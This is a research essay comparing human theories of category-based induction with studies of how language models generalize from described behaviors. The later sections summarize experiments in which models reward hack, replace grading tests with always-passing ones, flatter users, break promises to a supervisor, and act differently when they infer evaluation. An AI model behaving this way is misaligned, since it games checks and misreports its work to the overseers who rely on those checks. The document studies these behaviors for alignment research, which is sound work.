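Medin and colleagues adapt Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication but give no formula. In that theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what someone believes and the less effort it takes to process. This implies that when people ask why someone chose a premise, they will settle on the reason that comes to mind most easily.

The reason can be a cause, so the theory covers cases where similarity gives the wrong answer. Cows are not much like grass, and the smallest category containing both is living things. Yet someone who hears that grass contains an enzyme may well expect to find it in cows, because cows eat grass. Making the reason easier to find should also be able to strengthen an argument. Medin and colleagues predict that people may find it more convincing that a property of grain extends to mice and hawks than that it extends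 to hawks. This is a logical mistake, since the first conclusion includes the second, but mentioning mice suggests how the property could reach hawks, which eat mice that have eaten grain.

A second trained habit would then matter mainly for the explanation it suggests. If a model is trained to put chocolate in both omelettes and soup, the two habits suggest a fondness for chocolate, whereas chocolate in omelettes and a rhymed comment after a poem suggest an explanation based on what the documents say about reward models.

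The theory's weakness is that almost any result can seem relevant in hindsight, and Medin and colleagues acknowledge this danger of circularity. A researcher can measure similarity in a separate task and use it to predict how people will reason, but predicting which reason will come to mind requires knowing much more about the particular argument. Medin and colleagues therefore chose their cases in advance and asked students to explain their ratings. Researchers experimenting on a language model would similarly have to name the conspicuous trait before training.

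### A character instead of a category

The persona selection model resembles the Bayesian account, with characters in place of categories. As Marks and colleagues state it, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over the characters that a chatbot might have. Training on a response y to a request x shifts weight toward characters likely to give it:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

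The result is still a distribution, so the chatbot need not act like the same character in every conversation.

An odd example can be stronger evidence about a chatbot's character than a typical one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot has a 90% probability of being an ordinary assistant, 5% of being a chocolate lover, and 5% of being an exploiter of graders. The last two put chocolate in 90% of all recipes, while the ordinary assistant puts it in 30% of cakes and 0.1% of omelettes. Seeing one chocolate cake raises the probability of the exploiter from 5% to 12.5%, while seeing one chocolate omelette instead raises it to 49.5%.

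The omelette gives no evidence for the exploiter over the chocolate lover, and chocolate soup would still leave the two equally likely. But if the exploiter adds a rhymed comment after a poem 90% of the time and the other characters do so 1% of the time, seeing one raises the probability of the exploiter to 99%. Varied training rules out other characters, so the persona account also predicts a diversity effect.

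However, the two accounts treat narrow training differently. The formula for characters concerns the response given the request, and the developer chooses the requests. When a user asks for code, a chatbot with only the code habits is as likely to show a code habit as one with all seven habits. A thousand such examples therefore give no reason to prefer the narrower character. Ordinary poems without rhymed comments would give one, because the broader character would probably have responded differently. A developer could test this by adding such poems to one of two otherwise identical training sets.

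The persona account can also predict different effects from training on similar responses. Marks and colleagues consider a chatbot that should keep its developer's instructions secret. It could claim not to know them or say that it cannot share them. Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the false claim to make the chatbot more willing to lie in general. In another example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to describe the United States as having 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century, which similarity between the topics would hardly have suggested.

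Researchers found a pattern of internal activity in versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers could increase or reduce the harmful behavior by strengthening or weakening this pattern. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can select a character the model had already learned, but it is weaker support for the idea that the model weighs characters as Bayes' rule requires.

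A more recent version concerns how far a behavior spreads from one context to another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot has a default persona, which influences its behavior everywhere, and local personas that particular instructions bring out. Training should change the chatbot more broadly when the instructions used in training bring out a persona closer to the default.

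They trained 120 models on behaviors such as mentioning goblins in every answer, each under one of 15 sets of instructions. Before training, they measured how far each set moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. The greater the distance, the more the behavior stayed confined to the instructions used in training, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the distance. They first trained a model to respond under "playful" instructions much as it would without them, and then trained it under those instructions to praise users' solutions. The gap in how often it endorsed wrong solutions under the playful instructions and under others shrank from 26 percentage points to 5.6. Making the playful instructions resemble other unusual ones also shrank the gap, though less, so closeness to the default persona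 may not fully explain the effect.

All of this work concerns one behavior appearing in new contexts, whereas described-only members are different behaviors. But it suggests that an experiment on adoption should control the instructions given during training. Training on the same chocolate recipes might generalize further if the chatbot gets no special instructions than if it is first told to play an eccentric chef.

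### What the documents contribute

On the similarity-coverage model, the documents create the category and may also lead the language model to treat its members as more similar. On Sloman's account, the documents give each behavior an additional feature, "reward models overrate this". On the Bayesian account, they introduce the hypothesis that all these behaviors go together, or make it more plausible.

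These differences show up if the documents describe more behaviors while the training stays the same. Suppose the documents add three outliers to the list of seven, each with a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. After training on one code habit, the strength for an advice habit falls from 0.293 to 0.25 on the similarity-coverage model, because there is more to cover. On the Bayesian account with two hypotheses, it falls from 0.22 to 0.17, because the wide hypothesis now includes more behaviors. On Sloman's model it stays the same, because the features of the code and advice habits haven't changed. Researchers could test these predictions with few resources by lengthening the list, though they would have to keep the number of documents about each original behavior constant.

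On the persona account, the content of the documents matters more than the length of the list. Marks and colleagues regard documents, like training examples, as evidence about the chatbot's character. In one experiment they cite, documents stated that a particular model adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then did so when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated. Those documents were about the model itself, whereas documents about what graders overrate give the model no reason to act until something suggests that it is the kind of chatbot that cares about graders, as training on chocolate omelettes might. This would explain why the documents alone did not make Anthropic's model exploit the errors.

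### What gradient descent does

All these accounts describe a learner that compares cases or weighs hypotheses. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which does neither explicitly. For each training example, it works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the desired response, and then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that increases it. Whether another behavior also becomes more likely depends on whether the same changes happen to favor it. For one small step on a chocolate recipe, the effect on rhymed comments is approximately

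change in log P(rhyme) ≈ step size × (g_chocolate · g_rhyme)

where each g is a list of how sensitive the log probability of that response is to each parameter. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

This product is a kind of similarity that comes from the parameters, and it can differ greatly from a person's judgment of similarity. It involves no category or character. The product is also symmetric, so a training step on rhymes would help chocolate as much as the reverse. If a typical behavior spreads to an odd one more than the odd one spreads to it, the cause must be something else, such as how common each behavior was before training or changes that build up over many steps.

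Of the psychological models, Sloman's is the closest to fine-tuning. His network also learns by adjusting weights, and the adjustments are small when it already predicted the premise. In gradient descent, too, the adjustments shrink as a response becomes more probable. Training on chocolate omelettes may therefore change a model more than training on chocolate cakes just because the omelettes were less probable, without any inference about character. To rule this out, researchers could wait to compare the two models until both have learned their recipes equally well. Unlike the features in Sloman's model, which are fixed in advance, a language model's internal features can change during training.

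None of this shows that the other accounts are wrong. Pretraining might arrange the parameters so that small adjustments have much the same effect as choosing among characters. Marks and colleagues think that training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. But they think equating fine-tuning with updating a distribution over hypotheses is somewhat too strong. For example, small models trained on hard chess puzzles appear to learn new abilities.

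They also describe how a chatbot could acquire a disposition that belongs to none of its characters. If developers train it to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever the user seems bored. The chatbot as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even though no single character did. Likewise, a model might learn to do whatever graders reward without representing a character who cares about graders.

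The psychological formulas also do not include training settings. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which tries to predict how strongly a trained trait will appear in new domains, treats the fine-tuned model as the product of its original parameters and a particular configuration of settings. Two models could start with the same similarities between habits and learn from the same chocolate recipes, yet differ in how often they rhyme because training made small adjustments to one and large adjustments to the other.

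## Whether language models judge written induction arguments as people do

Several of these accounts assume that a language model treats some things as more alike than others, and some as more typical. Researchers can check this without training any behavior by giving a model the same kind of written arguments that psychologists gave to students. If a model doesn't treat robins as more typical birds than penguins, there is little reason to expect it to treat some grader errors as more typical than others.

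Early models distinguished typical from atypical examples only weakly. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) tested models such as BERT and GPT-2. Because these models were poor at answering questions, the study measured the probability they assigned to "All birds can dax" after the sentence "Robins can dax". "Dax" is an invented word, so the property is blank. The study used 12,180 such pairs of sentences in ten categories and compared the results with typicality ratings that people had given in the 1970s.

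A model that has just read "can dax" tends to repeat it, whether the next sentence is about birds or fruit. Misra and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the same property for an unrelated category, and the effect of shuffling the words of the premise. These two factors explained 43% of the variation in the scores. With their influence removed, the correlations with human typicality ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.45, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones.

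### Flies, bees and orangutans

For *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Han, Ransom and colleagues wrote 792 pairs of arguments to test eleven of the effects that Osherson and colleagues described. They asked 110 people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-3.5 did poorly and often seemed to respond to superficial features, such as which argument came first.

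The table shows in how many of three domains (mammals, birds and vehicles) people and GPT-4 each reliably preferred the argument that earlier research predicts is stronger. "Reversed" means they reliably preferred the other argument.

| What should make an argument stronger | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A premise more similar to the conclusion | 3 | 3 |
| A more typical premise | 3 | 3 |
| A narrower conclusion, such as all birds instead of all animals | 3 | 3 |
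| An extra premise from the same category (conclusion about the whole category) | 3 | 3 |
| An extra premise from the same category (conclusion about one kind) | 1 | 3 |
| More varied premises (whole category) | 0, 1 reversed | 2 |
| More varied premises (one kind) | 0, 1 reversed | 0 |
| Leaving out a premise from another category (whole category) | 3 | 2 |
| Leaving out a premise from another category (one kind) | 2 | 0, 3 reversed |
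| Reasoning from a typical kind to an odd one instead of the reverse | 1 | 0 |
| A conclusion about the whole category instead of an odd member | 1 | 0, 1 reversed |

GPT-4 answered each pair once, giving 24 answers per effect and domain, compared with about 220 from people, so a zero for GPT-4 is weaker evidence that an effect is absent than a zero for people. On the other hand, the researchers tried four prompts and reported the most successful, which told GPT-4 to write down its reasoning first.

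People and GPT-4 disagree most clearly about premises from outside the category, such as orangutans in an argument from flies to bees. People usually find that the extra premise weakens the argument, but GPT-4 rated the argument stronger, often explaining that more examples strengthen a conclusion. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have accounted for why someone would choose those premises, since a helpful person arguing about bees probably wouldn't mention orangutans. If fine-tuning worked like GPT-4's judgments, training on an additional behavior from outside the described category would not reduce adoption within it, whereas human reasoning predicts that it would.

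Oddly, GPT-4 showed the diversity effect for whole categories and the people did not, so its answers were closer than theirs to the textbook account of human reasoning. For vehicles, people even preferred the less varied premises. Han and colleagues found no obvious fault in their design, but suspect that people saw so many different animals and vehicles in one session that the differences within any single argument seemed small. GPT-4 may also have learned about the diversity effect from its pretraining data.

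Han and colleagues also had people and models rate arguments one at a time. For conclusions about a single kind, such as storks, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model did when it used human similarity ratings. But for single-premise arguments about all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to draw conclusions beyond the stated facts.

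They then asked GPT-4 how similar the animals were and put its answers into the similarity-coverage formula. For these arguments about all mammals, the formula matched people better than GPT-4's own ratings did. So a model can make fairly humanlike similarity judgments without using them when it rates arguments. Sudeep Bhatia's *Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (2024) similarly found that leading models failed to reproduce human patterns of induction, while psychological theories reproduced several of them when supplied with the models' representations. Measuring how similar behaviors are in a model and applying a formula may therefore predict which ones it will adopt better than asking the model.

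### Newer models and narrower questions

Nobody appears to have repeated all eleven tests on current models, so GPT-4's mistake about orangutans may no longer occur. More recent studies are narrower. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* used the game about numbers from 1 to 100. It reports that people could generalize from a single example and used both rules and similarity, while language models needed more examples and relied more on mathematical rules. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used Italian words to test whether models recognize which of two items is more typical of a category, for example that a glass tumbler is a more typical glass than a shot glass. The models did better on pairs that differed more in how readily people name each item.

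Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, studied how the wording of a premise affects models' inferences. They first checked whether ten models that accept both pictures and text could recognize objects in photographs and understood "all" and "some". Only two passed, both versions of Qwen3-VL. These models then read that all bears, bears, or some bears had an invented property, and said whether the bear in a picture had it. Like children and adults in an earlier experiment, they were most inclined to say yes after "all bears", less after "bears", and least after "some bears". Training documents that say "reward models overrate rhymes" might likewise have a stronger effect than documents that say "some reward models overrate rhymes".

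### Birds, bees and penguins

When a model extends a property from birds to robins, it could be relying on the fact that robins are birds or on their similarity to birds in general. The corresponding question for fine-tuning is whether a behavior has to resemble the trained one or only has to be on the same list. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate category membership from similarity with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" They used 2,016 pairs in which the second thing belonged to the first category and 2,016 in which it did not. Half of the non-members were similar to the category, as bees are to birds, and the other half were dissimilar, as cabinets are to birds.

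Across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the answers agreed with category membership 79% to 90% of the time. The probability of a "yes" also rose with similarity, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 when the researchers derived similarity from people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. On average, the models answered yes even for dissimilar members of the category and no even for similar non-members, although Llama 3 tended to answer yes for similar non-members under one of the two similarity measures. Membership seems to have mostly determined the answer, while similarity affected how certain it was.

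Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for a part of the models' internal activity that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. If they had found it, copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids would change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". Such interventions had the expected result in 80% to 85% of cases. The figure fell to between 63% and 67% for pairs where similarity and membership conflict, such as members that don't resemble the rest of a category and non-members that resemble it.

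They conclude that similarity and category membership are entangled in these models. The fall may partly have a simpler cause, which is that the models' ordinary answers are also less accurate for such pairs. It was also only 3 to 5 percentage points when the measure of similarity was based on how people use words in text. But if the entanglement is real, documents that put chocolate and rhymes on the same list might also make the two habits more similar inside the model, and an experiment could not easily vary similarity and category membership separately.

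### Bisder and ruper

In all these studies, the premise is in the prompt. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) instead trained the premise into the model's parameters, which is closer to fine-tuning on a behavior. They first trained three models related to BERT to label statements such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. Then they trained each model to label "robins can dax" as true and tested it on other animals. The models extended the ability more readily to other birds than to animals that aren't birds. However, the pretraining data already included text about real birds, so the experiment could not show how the models had learned the category.

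Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing the categories too. They made up eight things with names like "bisder" and "ruper" and arranged them in four pairs, which form two groups of four. Two things in the same pair share six properties, two from different pairs in the same group share four, and two from different groups share two. The properties are also nonsense, such as "gruffles deakly". No sentence mentions a pair or group, so a model can discover them only from the shared properties.

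The researchers took partly trained models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and continued their pretraining on ordinary text. For the first 5,000 steps, sentences about the eight things made up about 2% to 4% of the text. One additional property appeared only with bisder. To find out whether a model extended it to ruper, bisder's partner, they calculated

induction advantage = log P(bisder's property | ruper) − average log P(an outsider's property | ruper)

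where each outsider's property had appeared only with one thing from another pair. They averaged the result over twelve sentence patterns, ten of which the models had not seen in training. The properties they compared used the same verb and differed only in the adverb, so a model could not favor one because its verb was more familiar.

As training went on, the models came to give the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to statements that applied bisder's property to ruper, and the lowest to statements that applied the outsiders' properties to ruper. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the difference between the last two disappeared. This is good evidence that the models had learned the pairs from the properties their members shared. The models' internal activity for the eight names also came to reflect the tournament. After training, a clustering method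 could recover the tournament perfectly from the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which it could not do before.

Sobotka and colleagues tested only whether a property spreads more within a pair than outside it, so their results do not show whether sensitivity to typicality or diversity develops, or in what order. No member of such a regular arrangement is more typical than another. But researchers could easily adapt the method to test diversity by teaching the new property to two of the eight things, either from the same pair or from opposite halves of the tournament, and measuring how far it spreads to the rest.

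More pretraining before the invented facts made the induction advantage larger. Surprisingly, larger models had a smaller advantage after training on the same facts. The researchers think that a large model can quickly memorize each fact separately, while a small one more easily learns what the members of a pair have in common. In the Pythia family, larger models memorized faster and generalized less early on, which fits this explanation. But each model kept the learning rate from its original training, so the models differed in learning rate as well as size. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and larger models might generalize better with more data. In the Pangolin experiments, larger models were better at acting on descriptions.

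After training on the invented sentences stopped, the models forgot both the facts and the pairs within a few hundred steps of training on ordinary text. If behavior training also made a model forget a described category, it could do so before the category had much influence. This does not always happen, since Anthropic's model retained enough to exploit errors it had only read about.

Sobotka and colleagues also trained models on one arrangement of the eight names and then on a conflicting one. The models lost the first arrangement and learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first. A model that already associates chocolate with food and rhymes with poetry might similarly have trouble learning to group them as things that graders overrate. The partners in this experiment also shared six properties, while two habits on a list of grader errors may share little except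 being on the list. Sobotka and colleagues note that a category label would formally be one more shared property, but they did not test whether a label alone is enough.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

A model could judge arguments exactly as people do and still generalize differently from training, because training changes its parameters and reading a premise in a prompt does not. The ideal study would give one model the same premises about robins or penguins, once in a prompt and once through training, and measure how widely it extends each property to other animals. No published study seems to have done this, but two have compared prompting with training for conclusions that follow logically from the premises.

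Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one test, the model was given descriptions of fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and then had to name the film's director. It was almost always right when all the descriptions were in its prompt, but almost always wrong when it had been fine-tuned on them instead.

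The researchers also invented a world of 110 categories with nonsense names and described it in 2,200 short articles. Again, the model usually drew more correct conclusions from articles in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them. But having the articles in the prompt hardly helped when they gave only a thing's category and the model had to infer its other properties. This task remained difficult, and it is the case most like a behavior that documents merely list.

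In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland compared people with three models of about 70 billion parameters. Both learned who was better at chess among five famous Americans, such as Einstein and Lincoln. The fine-tuned models remembered every sentence they had trained on, but were at chance on questions that gave the same two people in the opposite order. Their overall accuracy was 73% to 79%, depending on the version of the ranking, against 86% to 90% for people. Models given the sentences in the prompt did better than the fine-tuned ones but worse than people.

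The people who did best had worked out the whole ranking as they learned, without being told to. When the researchers put the ranking in the prompt, one model answered almost perfectly. The fine-tuned models may have done badly partly because they trained on the same few sentences 75 times, without the paraphrases that helped in the Pangolin experiments.

The prompt can also change which categories a model uses. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one grouping of invented things, then prompted them with examples that implied another. As the prompt repeated these examples, the models began to extend properties according to the new grouping. A test of adoption that mentions several of the described habits together could therefore produce a pattern the model would not show in ordinary use.

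Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training documents in its prompt, had it write down what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This improved what models learned from fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model often did better than one with the original documents in its prompt. In an adoption experiment, the model that writes the training documents may add such conclusions without being asked. If some of the documents include the conclusion that a chatbot that adds chocolate to raise its score would also add rhymes, the trained model may adopt rhymes because that conclusion was in its training data, regardless of how similar or typical the two habits are.

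## What descriptions do when no described behavior is trained

If a model starts writing rhymed comments after training on chocolate recipes, the documents describing these behaviors might have caused part of the change on their own. To measure that part, researchers need a model trained on the documents but not on any of the described behaviors. Anthropic's documents about reward models did not change its model's behavior on their own, but documents about the chatbot itself can.

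### Claude as an exploiter of rewards

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on invented documents about Claude and reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request. The "always" documents describe Claude as wanting above all to maximize its reward and reward hacking at every opportunity, while the "never" documents describe it as wanting above all to do what the user intends and never reward hacking. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms, without demonstrations. Words related to AI and reward are about equally common in both, so a difference between the resulting models should come from the claims about Claude and not from the topic.

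The "always" documents totaled 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the "never" documents 92.3 million. The models went through them three times. The "always" documents were longer because they included extra facts connecting the pursuit of reward with reward hacking. But most of the change in behavior came within the first 59 million tokens, so the researchers doubt that the difference in length mattered much.

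The researchers used a series of pretrained models of different sizes, the largest called XL, and the pretrained version of Claude Haiku. In each of three tests, they asked the model to reason in a scratchpad that supposedly nobody would check.

- In the first, another model had invented tasks that tempt a chatbot to cheat a little, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A judge model then checked whether the review exaggerated the features or played down reported problems.
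- In the second, users described their political views and asked a political question, to see whether the model would tell them what they wanted to hear.
- The third consisted of simple Python problems. The prompt included the code that would grade the answer, with a flaw that let the model replace the test with one that always passes, and comments that pointed out the flaw.

| Behavior | Model | No documents | "Always" | "Never" |
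|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on invented tasks | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking on invented tasks | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward on invented tasks | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward on invented tasks | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Trying to replace the Python test | Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The Python figures come from models that had also gone through a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the format of their answers. After the same training, the "always" documents made Haiku more deceptive on the invented tasks and more likely to agree with users' politics, while the "never" documents made it less likely to agree with them.

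The "always" documents describe Claude as exploiting its reward whenever it can, but XL did so on only 9.1% of the invented tasks. The same gap between stating a behavior and performing it appeared with Pangolin. The effect also varied by model. The "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model, L, and the researchers don't know why. The "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task anyway.

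The "never" documents made XL exploit its reward less but reason about reward more often. Some of these documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, so XL was still trained on a lot of text about earning reward. A description can therefore make a model reason about a motive more often while reducing the behavior that usually goes with it.

Which behavior changed most depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Reward hacking on the invented tasks rose by three to four percentage points, roughly doubling. Attempts to replace the Python test rose by only 0.07 points, but that made them more than four times as common. Only the Haiku trained on the "always" documents ever succeeded in replacing the test, in 0.03% of cases.

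In the induction studies, people extend a property of all animals more readily to mammals than to reptiles. A document that describes Claude as a reward hacker in general resembles a premise about a whole category, so it might likewise increase typical reward hacks more than marginal ones. I doubt a fair test would show that typicality explains the fourfold increase, even though replacing a test is a typical reward hack and flattering a phone is a marginal one, because the behaviors differ in too many other ways. Replacing the test requires noticing the flaw and writing code to exploit it, whereas the criteria on the invented tasks were so loose that an honest response could meet them, for example by using pretentious language.

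### Descriptions of good and bad AIs

Hu and colleagues added their documents after pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) instead mixed documents about AI into pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents making up about 1% of the text. One model was trained on documents in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behave well, and another on documents in which they deceive people or seek power.

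Each test question described such a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The researchers had generated documents about AIs in similar situations for 2,671 questions, with around 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and had generated none for another 1,503. If adoption depends on similarity to what the documents describe, the documents should affect answers to those 1,503 questions less.

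| Added documents | Bad action chosen, similar situations in documents | Bad action chosen, no such documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The prediction holds for the documents about bad behavior, though the effect is small even where it appears. The documents about good behavior changed the answers almost as much on questions they didn't cover as on questions they did. These models may have learned something simpler than a disposition to behave well, such as choosing whichever option sounds more responsible, which would work on any question of this form. The documents also showed AIs making the choice and explained why the AIs rejected the alternative, so they were closer to demonstrations than the documents about Claude were.

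In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes. They first trained the models on documents describing a charter with seven rules for choosing a ship, then on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules, and tested them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model, followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on the same examples but not the documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

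Many of the documents included examples of models obeying the charter. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two untrained rules with the same amount of plain description, the benefit of the documents shrank in both models. So including some demonstrations in the documents can raise the adoption rate above what description alone would produce.

### What later training removes

Hu and colleagues next gave Haiku training closer to what a commercial chatbot receives. Some copies learned from example responses, and others were trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both kinds of training reduced attempts to replace the Python test to about zero. They also removed the extra deception, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, after which deceptive reasoning still appeared in 1.5% of cases instead of 0.1%.

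Milder behaviors lasted longer. Models that had read the "always" documents still exploited their reward slightly more often on the invented tasks, although some of the differences could be noise. The "never" documents still reduced reward hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after training on example responses. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning uses responses the model wrote itself, while example responses come from elsewhere and replace more of its existing behavior. Commercial developers usually apply both in sequence, which would probably remove more of the documents' effect.

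In another experiment, they first trained models on demonstrations of helpfulness, after which the models all reasoned about reward only rarely. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both exploitative and honest solutions. All the models exploited the grader more as training went on, but those that had read the "always" documents also reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The documents therefore still affected what the models learned, even though their influence had almost disappeared from the models' responses. In the film-review experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the descriptions also affected the model once reinforcement learning rewarded it for acting on them.

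Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. The training used far more text about one subject than a model would normally see, and it made the models somewhat less capable. Several effects are also small compared with their error bars, which cover only about one standard error.

A small amount of later training can override a description. In another experiment with the ships, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13%. Both versions still endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation, so asking them about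 it would not have revealed the change.

After Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training, the effect of the documents about misbehaving AIs reversed. The model trained on these documents now chose bad actions less often than the model trained without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early might make it easier for later training to target. The documents about good behavior kept much of their advantage. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents.

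### When the disposition comes first

A document about what graders reward gives a model a reason to change its behavior only if the model already tends to do what graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used this to measure that tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. If the run also taught the model to do whatever earns a high score, documents about an invented grader preference should influence the later versions more.

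Most of the invented preferences concerned Python style, such as double or single quotation marks, where neither choice is better. The documents described only what someone rewards or prefers, so they contained no descriptions of model behavior to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about one party's preference at a time. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents named. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used the style. The researchers call this belief transfer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that documents can also simply make a style more salient.

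They solved both problems by giving the grader and another party opposite preferences and training two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of double quotes if the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes if users prefer them

If the documents only make double quotes more salient, the effect is the same in both copies and the gap is zero. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse.

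The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which make six pairs. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of every version of o3 for each combination of pair and style. With three choices of style, that made 36 copies per version. They trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half for each party in the pair, totaling some 20 million tokens.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor was larger in the last version than in the first, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at acting on documents of any kind. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and on one test the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

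### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In their test, the model can finish a coding task only by using a certain tool, but must first promise a supervisor not to use that tool. One copy was trained on text saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other on text saying the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

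| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. Its behavior changed when it read that the grader rewards honesty. The early version became more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. The large gap is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, but not that a description made the model adopt a new behavior. The results on coding style are better evidence of that.

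The growing gap has other possible explanations. The late version mentioned the invented preferences more often in its reasoning, so it may have recalled them more often when they were relevant. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap on the coding tests still grew. However, on the ten tests they added to their original four, at most 1.1% of the early version's responses did so. All the versions also come from one training run, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model and got rates within six points of one another, far less than a gap of 78 points.

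The result also depends on putting the preferences in training documents. When Højmark and colleagues stated them in the prompt instead, the late version did not side with the grader more than the early one. They think a capable model may recognize such a conflict as a test and do what the tester appears to want. Using a model's answers to written premises to judge how it generalizes would have the same problem if the model infers what the premises are for.

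### Learning to cheat before reading about quotation marks

The comparison closest to the chocolate experiment uses two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and they had learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original versions the same documents about coding style. For the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, learning to cheat increased the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it increased the gap from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less, but the documents may also have had less effect on Kimi because they were about OpenAI's graders.

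Here the stages were reversed. The models first learned to satisfy a grader by editing tests, then read about a way of building lists that graders reward. They adopted it more readily than models that had not learned to edit tests. The two behaviors have little in common except that a grader rewards both, so if similarity explains the spread, it must be similarity in what graders reward. The result also fits the persona account, since a character who edits tests to pass them probably cares about satisfying graders.

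None of these experiments compares different choices of trained behavior. The o3 run involved many kinds of task, and the later versions had more training, so the growing gap could come from the amount of training, its variety, or both. Redwood's models learned to cheat by tampering with tests, and no comparison model learned a more ordinary way of pleasing graders, or several different ways.

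## Training on 47 of 52 described behaviors

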